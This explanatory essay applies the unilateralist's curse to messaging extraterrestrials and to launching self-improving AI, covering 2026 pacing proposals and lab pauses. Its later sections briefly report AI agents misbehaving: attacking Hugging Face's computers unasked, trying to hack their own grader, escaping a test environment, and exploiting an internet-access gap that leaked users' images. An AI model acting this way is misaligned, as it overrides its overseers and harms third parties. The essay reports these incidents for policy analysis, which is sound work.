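In 1974 the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan devised the first message, 1,679 bits (ones and zeros) long, for a ceremony at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which had just had a major upgrade. Nobody expected an answer. According to Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, they aimed it at a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, only to show what the telescope could do. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, still asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages. According to Gertz (2016), in *Reviewing METI*, Drake came to regret sending the message.

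People began sending messages to nearby stars in earnest in 1999, when Alexander Zaitsev's team used the radar at Evpatoria in Crimea to send "Cosmic Call" to four Sun-like stars. The team did not consult other SETI scientists. Team Encounter, a Texas company, funded the project by charging the public to include texts and pictures. The project cost about $100,000, according to Centauri Dreams. Perhaps 20 people helped to send the message, but only two, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, wrote it.

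Ukraine's space agency stopped the transmission after the first star. Press coverage had alarmed its officials, who had also heard that American deep-space stations had refused to send the message. Zaitsev hurried to Kyiv to reassure them, and the transmissions resumed on 30 June. A refusal by others who could have acted is evidence that should make anyone else who can act more cautious, but the officials relented after hearing from the man who most wanted to go ahead.

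Evpatoria sent more messages in 2001, 2003 and 2008, bringing the total number of targets to about twenty stars within 100 light-years. Smaller stations, some formerly owned by NASA, sold transmissions as publicity stunts. Their customers sent a Doritos commercial, an opera announcement in Klingon and a science fiction film.

The next dispute was at the SETI Institute in California. Two of its staff, Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak, proposed sending powerful signals to the nearest stars, and the institute's board refused. Vakoch then founded METI International to do it. In February 2015, 28 scientists, scholars and business leaders, including Elon Musk, signed a statement against sending anything before a worldwide discussion. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* quotes their reason, that nobody can predict whether extraterrestrials would be "benign or hostile".

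Vakoch was not persuaded. In 2016 he told Inside Outer Space that sending powerful signals was one of his organisation's top priorities. The following year METI International and a Catalan institute used a radar near Tromsø in Norway to send prime numbers and 36 short pieces of music to Luyten's star. As with the horsepox paper, a refusal in one place had only moved the project to another. Benford (2017) notes in *Whispering At The Stars* that the two organisations had not even consulted David Messerschmitt, an engineer on METI International's own advisory council.

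### The case for waiting

Gertz, who sat on the board that turned Vakoch down, says that the chance of a bad outcome lies somewhere between zero and 100%, and that nobody can narrow it further. Some supporters of messaging argue that we have no reason to think messaging is risky, since we know nothing about aliens. Gertz compares this to knowing nothing about wild mushrooms and eating whichever ones look delicious.

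Gertz also rejects the argument that fifty years of listening have failed and it is time to try something else. By 2016 the SETI Institute had examined fewer than one in 50 million of the galaxy's stars, for about ten minutes each. A new $100 million search had just begun. Shostak was predicting a detection within twenty years, and Gertz asks why Shostak could not wait at least that long.

Distance may not protect us. Gertz thinks aliens are unlikely to cross space for food, water or minerals, but they could send a small projectile at a large fraction of the speed of light, or a self-replicating pathogen, perhaps because they fear what humanity could become. He presents these only as possibilities. He also suggests a milder loss, which is that if civilisations trade in knowledge, a sender who gives away all of ours leaves humanity with nothing to trade.

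Gertz's most persuasive point is that senders are unprepared to receive a reply, which depends little on what aliens are like. If someone messages a star 29 light-years away, the earliest possible reply arrives in 58 years, and it may come when the star is below a given telescope's horizon. Senders would need several telescopes spaced around the world, watching for years. He calculates that with four dedicated telescopes and ten years of listening per star, a century's work would allow about 80 messages and at most 40 replies. No sender had arranged anything like this, so they were accepting the risk of a hostile listener while probably missing a friendly answer. But this is an argument for better planning, and a sender could answer it by reserving the telescopes.

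Former diplomat Michael Michaud wants the world to decide properly whether to send messages, whichever way the decision goes. He tells Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) that the purpose is "not to prevent communication". The article suggests an international dialogue led by a body such as the UN Security Council. But the permanent members' vetoes would make messaging a spoiler case, in which any one of them could block it. A majority vote in a larger assembly would avoid this.

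The philosopher Kelly Smith goes further in the programme of a workshop held by METI International (2017). He argues that even if the risk is tiny, scientists have no more right to accept it for humanity than doctors have to accept risks for their patients, so messaging needs something like humanity's informed consent.

### The case for sending

In 2016 the journal *Nature Physics* published an exchange on whether messaging is an existential risk. Mark Buchanan raised the danger in *Searching for trouble?*, and Vakoch replied with *In defence of METI*. Vakoch proposed that messaging projects should compete for time at publicly funded observatories, just as other experiments do, and should go ahead if reviewers found them convincing.

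Peer review would be better than nothing, since it takes the decision away from the person who wants to send the message. But reviewers of telescope proposals judge scientific merit. They have no special knowledge of how aliens would behave and no authority to accept a risk for everyone. A sender could also apply to one observatory after another until a panel agreed.

Vakoch's more original argument is that humans should speak first because older civilisations should be better at deciphering a strange message. Any civilisation we contact will almost certainly be older than ours, since we have had radio for only about a century, so communication is more likely to succeed if we send and they decode. In his Cato Unbound reply, *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014), the science fiction writer David Brin, who opposes messaging, called this perhaps the first cogent argument for it,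 though he still thought it failed. Even if the argument is right about how contact would work best, it doesn't show whether contact would be good for us.

The possible benefits are as large as the possible harms. An older civilisation might share scientific knowledge or explain how it survived its own technology. Some supporters of messaging think aliens already know about us and are waiting for a sign that we want to talk, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. At the same workshop as Smith, the astronomer Alan Penny argued that a message might persuade aliens to help us avoid destroying ourselves, or dissuade them from attacking us. Because we can't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, he saw no rational ground for choosing between sending and not sending. He also asked why people who fear messaging don't want to ban listening, which might be dangerous too.

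William Kitchen, an inventor of amusement rides, proposes using a powerful laser to broadcast a backup of Earth, including human history, art, the genomes of as many species as possible and instructions for recreating humans. The plan doesn't depend on a reply, but it would be valuable only if humanity died out and somebody friendly received the broadcast.

Vakoch also accuses listeners of inconsistency. NASA Watch quotes him as saying that everyone engaged in SETI already endorses transmissions, since a detected signal would set off a "cacophony of responses from Earth" that nobody could prevent. He may be right about what would happen after a detection, but the argument that others will act anyway is weak before one, because very few people are trying to send powerful messages now. If they stopped, there might be no such messages.

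### Whether it is too late to hide

The most popular defence of messaging is that it adds no risk. Vakoch says in Dorminey's *Hiding From Aliens Is No Longer An Option* that "it's too late to conceal ourselves", because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. One can test this claim against published figures.

A radio signal's range depends on its effective radiated power, meaning the transmitter's power multiplied by how tightly the antenna concentrates it in one direction. At twice the distance a signal is a quarter as strong, so the range grows only with the square root of the effective power. Ten million times the power reaches about 3,200 times as far. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, give the full relation:

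range ∝ √(P × G / (B × ν))

Here P is the transmitter's power, G the antenna's gain (how tightly it concentrates the signal), B the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the signal occupies) and ν the frequency. A pure tone has almost no bandwidth, so it can be detected from very far away, but a listener learns little from it except that a transmitter exists. A signal that carries information quickly needs more bandwidth and fades into the noise at a much shorter distance.

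The table gives estimates of how far away a receiver with an area of one square kilometre could detect various signals. A carrier wave is the steady tone that accompanies a television station's picture and sound.

| Signal | Effective power (watts) | Bandwidth (hertz) | Range (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone and television traffic | 1 billion | About 1 billion | 0.03 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 3 million | 1 | 50 |
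| Arecibo radar, pure tone | 80 trillion | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| Arecibo radar, wide band | 80 trillion | 20 million | 4.5 |
| Evpatoria radar, pure tone | 3 trillion | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Lone Signal, a project that sent the public's messages | 10 billion | 60,000 | 1.5 |

These figures are rough. For the wide-band Arecibo signal, for example, the formula gives about 14 light-years, not 4.5. But the signals differ so much that this discrepancy hardly matters.

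On these figures, a receiver of this size could not pick up *I Love Lucy* even from the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, although supporters of messaging like to say that aliens could be watching it. The receiver could detect the station's carrier wave out to about 50 light-years. According to Universe Today, Billingham and Benford estimate that tuning in to Earth's leakage would take an antenna of more than 20,000 square kilometres, which would cost humans about $60 trillion to build. Their estimate is much more pessimistic than the table, probably in part because tuning in to a broadcast takes far more energy than detecting a tone.

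Shostak replies that any civilisation able to harm us must be centuries ahead. He says that at 100 light-years our leakage is between 100 and a million times too weak for our own receivers to detect. But receivers improve about a hundredfold every century, so ours could detect it in one to three centuries. An advanced civilisation might also use its star's gravity as a lens. Gertz grants that this could work, but says the telescope would have to sit so far from the star that one orbit would take about 13,000 years. Earth would cross its narrow view at most once in that time, so aliens would need many millions of such telescopes to find us reliably. Shostak shows that an advanced civilisation could detect us if it knew where to look, but it may never have looked at Earth.

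Planetary radar is much easier to detect. Astronomers use it to track asteroids, and Arecibo's pure tone could in principle have been detected across the galaxy. But its beam covered only about a hundred-millionth of the sky. Gertz estimates that our earliest broadcasts have passed some 7,000 stars. Each time the radar pointed in a new direction, it therefore had about a one in 14,000 chance of hitting one of those stars, and any star it hit received the signal only briefly. Gertz suggests removing this risk by muting the radar whenever its target passes in front of a nearby star or the plane of the Milky Way.

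A deliberate message is aimed at a star, so it doesn't depend on luck to get there, but the messages sent so far have been weak. Benford calculates that the 2017 signal to Luyten's star had a hundredth of Arecibo's effective power, and that telescopes like ours could not have read it. Estimates of the 1999 message's range vary. Billingham thought that an array of one square kilometre could read it out to 19 light-years, whereas Centauri Dreams describes it as detectable out to 70. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that any extraterrestrial civilisation is much more likely to have noticed our leakage than any message yet sent.

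They infer that a message less detectable than the leakage adds no risk. That is right, but it applies only to messages too faint to be much use. A powerful signal to a star 80 light-years away could reveal us to a civilisation whose receivers would have missed the leakage. The leakage may also be shrinking, since cable and the internet are replacing broadcasts and digital television puts less of its power into the carrier wave.

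Aliens could also discover life on Earth without detecting radio signals. The geoscientist James Kasting points out that the telescopes NASA was studying in 2017 could detect oxygen on Earth-like planets up to about 30 light-years away. He thinks intelligent aliens within about 50 light-years probably know about us already. But oxygen has been in Earth's atmosphere for over two billion years, so its presence alone would not show them that Earth has technology, as a message would.

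It is therefore too late to hide from a nearby civilisation that has huge receivers and has watched us patiently, but it is not too late to hide from others. The argument that a message changes nothing for civilisations that already know about us is hard to reconcile with the hope that it might win us friends. If a greeting can change how aliens treat us, the change might be for the worse.

### Three policies for a question nobody can answer

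Haqq-Misra describes three policies for deciding whether to send a message when we don't know if contact would be good or bad. In his equation, the value of sending depends on M, the expected value of the aliens' response, and each policy is based on a different assumption about M.

| Policy | Assumption about M | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Negative | Send nothing, at least until a search succeeds |
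| Assumed benevolence | Zero or positive | Send when the benefits justify the expense |
| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Send if someone wants to pay for it, until either searching or sending succeeds |

Haqq-Misra thinks people have to choose an assumption about whether sending messages would bring benefit or harm, because only an actual detection could settle the question. Penny had argued this informally in 2012, and Haqq-Misra tried to prove it with the halting problem. He imagines a machine that takes everything we know as input and outputs "benefit", "harm" or nothing, and a second machine that halts if and only if the first one outputs an answer.

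But a valid proof would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could settle the METI question could also solve the halting problem. Also, only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable in Turing's sense. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer. We may never know which program is correct, but that is ordinary ignorance, which Penny's informal argument already covers.

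Preliminary neutrality is as definite an assumption as the other two, although it sounds more modest. It sets M to zero, which means that the possible benefits and harms cancel out exactly and only the cost of the transmission matters. As evidence, Haqq-Misra cites the lack of replies to the few messages that could have succeeded by now. This evidence is very weak, because by October 2026 even the 1999 message could have brought a reply only from a star less than 14 light-years away.

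Under this policy, all messaging would stop after the first success so that the world could discuss what to do. The pause would be useful if a search succeeded first, but if a message did, the aliens would know about us before the discussion began.

Even people who assume that extraterrestrials are benevolent have some reason to wait. Haqq-Misra notes that new telescopes will soon provide much better data on nearby planets, which will make it cheaper to choose promising targets. By waiting ten years, these optimists may get a better chance of contact for the same money.

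### The declarations on answering a signal

SETI scientists have had rules about replying to a signal since 1989, but they have never agreed on rules for sending the first message. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body of space experts, adopted the reply rules in a declaration, under which nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place. In 1995 its SETI committee drafted a second document, on sending communications, and in 2000 the UN committee on outer space received both.

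An attempt to extend the rules to first messages ended in a quarrel. Nautilus reports that at a meeting in Valencia in 2006, the SETI committee passed a resolution that allowed people to transmit without international consultation. Michaud and Billingham resigned in protest. Brin accused colleagues around the SETI Institute of clearing the way for messaging. Shostak denied this and said he saw no clear criteria for regulating messaging. In 2010 the committee adopted a shorter version of the 1989 declaration.

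The latest version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. Most of its eight principles are about checking a possible signal, announcing it, and protecting the data and the researchers. The seventh keeps the 2025 draft's rule that researchers should not reply before international consultations, and leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

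The final version also keeps the draft's footnote excluding first messages. Gertz had argued that the 1989 declaration already forbade METI, but the sentence he quotes covers only responses, and he has to add that the same rule "must surely apply before" a detection. The footnote now rules out that reading, so someone could send a powerful message to Luyten's star without breaking any of the eight principles.

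The academy's own reasoning makes this gap hard to defend. The International Academy of Astronautics' press release, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search for Extraterrestrial* (2026), describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. There is a case for stricter rules on replies, because they are more likely to reach somebody. But a first message could have the same consequences, and its sender would know even less about who might receive it.

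The declaration also has no legal force, and there are no penalties for ignoring its recommendations. Garrett and colleagues, who led the revision, report that their group considered asking organisations to sign it but decided that the declaration should be the collective responsibility of the SETI community. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, found no significant legal restrictions on messaging either.

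The revision took four years. In spring 2025, about 15% of the SETI committee's members commented on an early draft. In August the group invited more than 350 people, including young researchers and space lawyers, to comment on a new one. It received 30 responses on the content, so the press release overstates participation when it says the update "involved" more than 350 researchers. Over 70% of the 27 people who rated the whole draft gave it at least 8 out of 10. The rule on replies was the most contested part. The August draft offered softer wording than the year before, but the September version restored a plain statement that nobody should reply during consultations.

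The committee approved the text in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, with very high support among those who voted, and the academy's trustees then adopted it (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026, *A new version of the SETI protocols*). This was an open process for a small professional society. But the protocols place, at most, a moral obligation on people who search for signals, and a person who wants to send one may not belong to that group.

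Some scientists have proposed filling the gap with a process like Asilomar, an idea that Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) also discusses. Steven Dick, formerly NASA's chief historian, suggests dividing messages into classes of risk according to the strength of the signal, the distance of the star, and whether its planets are habitable or show signs of life. Each class would have its own rules, as each type of experiment did for recombinant DNA. A faint greeting might need no permission, while a powerful beam aimed at a planet with signs of life would. Dick would leave the decisions to practitioners and a board of advisers representing all sides, together with an established space organisation, which he considers more practical than going to the United Nations. Biologists could assess the danger of an experiment from what they knew about bacteria, but Dick's classes measure only how likely a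 message is to reach somebody, and not the harm that could follow.

### How the argument for restraint applies

The number of people who can send a message depends on how strong the signal has to be. Thousands could probably send a weak one. Wright and colleagues quote an estimate that around a dozen of the world's radio observatories are large enough to exchange signals with another star. Arecibo, the most powerful transmitter, collapsed in 2020. If there are twelve capable actors and a message would be harmful (V* = −1), the chance that at least one sends it is 87% when their errors are independent and 57% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The real chance in any one year is lower, because few observatories have considered sending a message and their owners have often said no. But lasers and cheaper equipment will increase the number of capable actors.

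The errors probably overlap less than one might expect. Everybody has the same evidence, which is almost none, so the disagreement must come from something else. Vakoch calls the debate "a cosmic ink blot test", and Gertz says that what people believe about aliens is a matter of personal taste. Adam Korbitz, a lawyer who studies the debate, suspects that people's feelings about messaging determine how they judge its risks and benefits. If so, the errors depend on temperament, which varies widely from person to person. Because there is so little information, sharing it cannot do much to correct these errors.

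Someone could send a message despite opposition from a large majority. The SETI researcher Dan Werthimer claims, without citing a survey, that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers think messaging is potentially dangerous and a bad idea. Even if he is right, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of fifty people with access to a transmitter disagreed.

Senders will probably never learn whether they made a mistake. Silence could mean that nobody was there, that nobody noticed, or that the reply arrived when no telescope was pointing the right way. An attack could take even longer to arrive than a reply. If someone at Luyten's star responded at once with a projectile travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive about 136 years after the message left Earth. By then everyone who sent the message would be dead, and people might have sent hundreds more because the first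 had apparently done no harm.

The chance of reaching anyone is very small. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate by Drake that the galaxy contains about 10,000 civilisations, which would put the nearest about 2,500 light-years away. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so any particular star would have about a one in ten million chance of hosting a civilisation. If one in ten civilisations would respond to a message by destroying humanity, sending a detectable message to one star would cause an expected 80 deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and far more if future generations count. That is a large expected harm for a publicity stunt, though the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

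A low chance that anyone is listening reduces the expected benefits of sending a message as well as the risks. Someone who defends a message by saying that it probably won't be heard therefore gives up most of the reason for sending it. The message may still have value as education or as practice in communicating with a very different mind, but as Brin points out, people can compose messages, and learn from doing so, without transmitting them.

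Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that an effective programme would have to transmit for at least hundreds or thousands of years, so delaying it by ten years would lose little. If Penny is right that the evidence favours neither side, waiting has the advantage of keeping both choices open. He could reply that the delay might be fatal if hostile aliens would have spared us after a greeting. But that scenario is much more specific than the general worry that contact might go badly, and it requires the aliens to attack during those ten years.

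A ten-year moratorium could become permanent. Benford wants a moratorium until there is an international consensus, but as with gene-edited babies, nobody has said how to tell when a consensus exists. Setting a fixed date for a vote would be fairer to people who want to send messages and give them more reason to comply. The moratorium would only need to cover messages that are easier to detect at the target star than Earth's ordinary leakage. Astronomers could still track asteroids, television stations could still broadcast, and people could still send fainter messages.

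## Launching AI that improves itself

There may never be a moment when someone decides to launch self-improving AI, the way someone decides to send a radio message into space. A company trains a new model, lets its researchers use it, and finds that it does a bit more of their work than the last one did. If this continues, people will eventually do very little of the work.

AI can begin improving itself before any product is released, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it to anyone. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but it wouldn't prevent this internal use.

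### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

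In both cases the company was assessing itself. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Judging by scores on a range of tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This result is based partly on models that Anthropic had not released.

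Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is sure faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate of 1.9 could easily be wrong. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so AI may have improved less at messier work. Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual researchers do.

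When AI speeds up AI research, progress can either accelerate or slow down, depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, with the same staff and computers. If the easy improvements run out and each generation takes twice as much research as the one before, it takes a third longer to build, so progress slows down. But if each generation takes only 1.2 times as much research, it takes 20% less time to build. If the first took a year, all the later ones, however many there were, would fit into the next four years, although something would obviously stop the process before then.

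In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that these feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining, and METR's report doesn't contradict that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the report concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. However, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

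### An act made of many small steps

The argument for restraint assumes a single irreversible act. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can study it before they build the next one, and stop if something looks wrong. They may be able to correct an early mistake, which the sender of a radio message cannot do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the risks are not "one-shot", because a disaster could happen at many stages, including long after the first AGI. People therefore get many chances to intervene, but getting through one stage safely does not prove that the next is safe.

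A warning helps only if every developer able to continue takes it seriously. If five developers see the same worrying result and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 59%. The curse applies here to how developers interpret the warning, because the one that finds it least worrying carries on.

Small steps also make it harder to know when to stop. Twenty steps that each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe add up to a risk of almost 10%. To avoid most of that risk, a developer would have to refuse to take one of the early steps, but nothing would distinguish that step from the ones before it.

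One solution is to choose a threshold in advance and treat crossing it as the launch. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic seems to have crossed it already, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose reading of the report and the policy is quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If she is right, the company crossed its own threshold without any visible moment of launch.

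Thresholds also depend on measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these are getting harder to make. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. If each company measures its own models, the one that most underestimates their abilities will be the last to notice that it has crossed a threshold.

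A waiting period would create a moment of decision and require little measurement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait between generations hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude would be enough once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. In Anthropic's defence, a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Waiting 14 days makes a six-month generation 8% longer but doubles the length of a two-week one. Even so, a 14-day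 wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, far more than people could study carefully, while a 90-day wait would allow at most four.

### Demands for a collective decision

The strictest demand for a collective decision is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

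These two conditions match the two main arguments for restraint. Requiring scientific consensus protects against error, since the most optimistic developer no longer decides. Requiring public buy-in makes consent necessary. However, the statement has the same weakness as the 2015 declaration on gene-edited babies, because it doesn't specify who decides when its conditions are met. It also prohibits superintelligence but not the process that could lead to it. A company could automate more and more of its research without intending to build superintelligence, and break the prohibition only when it was too late to go back.

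The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. As thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted a way to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatories at first, including Amodei and Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

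Someone has to do this work before anybody can wait for a collective decision, even if it may seem timid. The employees didn't want to end up like people who hope to message extraterrestrials, who have no institution to ask. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a more urgent appeal for AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

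Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack, and they also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

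He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also writes that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would allow more public debate. But his September plan does not give the public a right to refuse AI.

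In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could block the training or deployment of a model. A few hours after he published the essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. They gave governments no specific role, and Diario TI notes that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

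OpenAI's proposal resembles a vote among the capable actors, whereas Amodei's leaves the decision to a national authority that answers to some of the people at risk. Amodei's proposal is better on grounds of consent, but it still gives people in other countries no say.

thezvi asks a useful question in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: would Amodei support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it? Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives as his reasons that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. A universal pause would remove the first reason but not the others. If he would still oppose it, he disagrees with its supporters about the value of continuing, and not only about what rivals would do. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI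 could not be safe, but that leaves the decision with Anthropic.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei.

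Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Letting each company hold back when it sees a reason to is a coherent alternative to a collective decision. But this policy fails in the model of the unilateralist's curse, because the company that sees no reason to hold back goes ahead.

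Trump's view is harder to answer within that model. If what matters most is who gets powerful AI first, a country could do harm by waiting even if everyone correctly estimated the technical danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, likewise argues that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that shortly after the 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

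China's leaders did not welcome the idea of slowing down either. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from decisions about AI. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting the chips it can buy. He thinks the restrictions are necessary to prevent an authoritarian state from taking the lead. But a country has less reason to join an agreement that would also keep it behind.

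Some people also oppose slowing down because they expect it to slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, present the argument fairly. Researchers may need powerful systems to study and to help with the research, so a slower race might leave them little better prepared. This argument was probably good in 2023 but is weaker now. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about safety, and if he is right, researchers could use the extra time to learn from the models they already have.

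According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The United States government can therefore already overrule an optimistic developer about releasing a model, but release controls alone do not stop a company from using that model to build the next one.

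### Pauses after accidents and pauses for consent

Both leading companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its most advanced models | A model had escaped from its test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after several incidents |
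| OpenAI, autumn | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns from internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model, until at least January | A higher standard of safety |
| Anthropic, November | The use of each new frontier model to improve its successors, for 14 days | To keep development from accelerating out of control |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause, when OpenAI also moved resources into safety. The September pause followed further incidents, described in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026). During training, one agent doing a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

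A company that stops after an accident has lowered its estimate of how safe it would be to continue. Even a selfish company might stop then, to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. To follow the argument for restraint, a company would have to hold back because others had not agreed, even though it still thought it should go ahead. None of these five decisions clearly does that.

The 14-day wait is more like the principle of conformity than Anthropic's delay to its training is, because the wait applies even if Anthropic is sure that a particular model is safe, though it ends without anyone else's approval. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay, but Anthropic chose the standard and will judge for itself in January whether it has met it. The delay is also incomplete. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued,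 which will make up for some of the lost time.

In September, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that will stop only if its rivals stop is asking them to cooperate in a pause, but under the argument for restraint it would need their agreement to continue.

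Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since done so for weeks at a time, but a company that can slow down for six weeks may not be able to do so for a year. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

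The companies' long-term promises have weakened in one important respect. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it may continue if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Like the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's careless release, this makes safety depend partly on what others do. Neither the old pledge nor the new policy requires anyone else's consent, but the old pledge would have applied even when a race was closest, which is probably when a company is most tempted to take risks.

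In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Amodei says its steps are similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. But thezvi argues that the companies have not given those evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Even perfect audits would mostly show whether a company was following its own rules, and would not give anyone else a say in what those rules allowed.

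The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A report from one country could warn the other about a danger it had not noticed, and regular contact might make each less suspicious that the other is about to race ahead. But neither country has agreed to ask the other before launching AI that improves itself.

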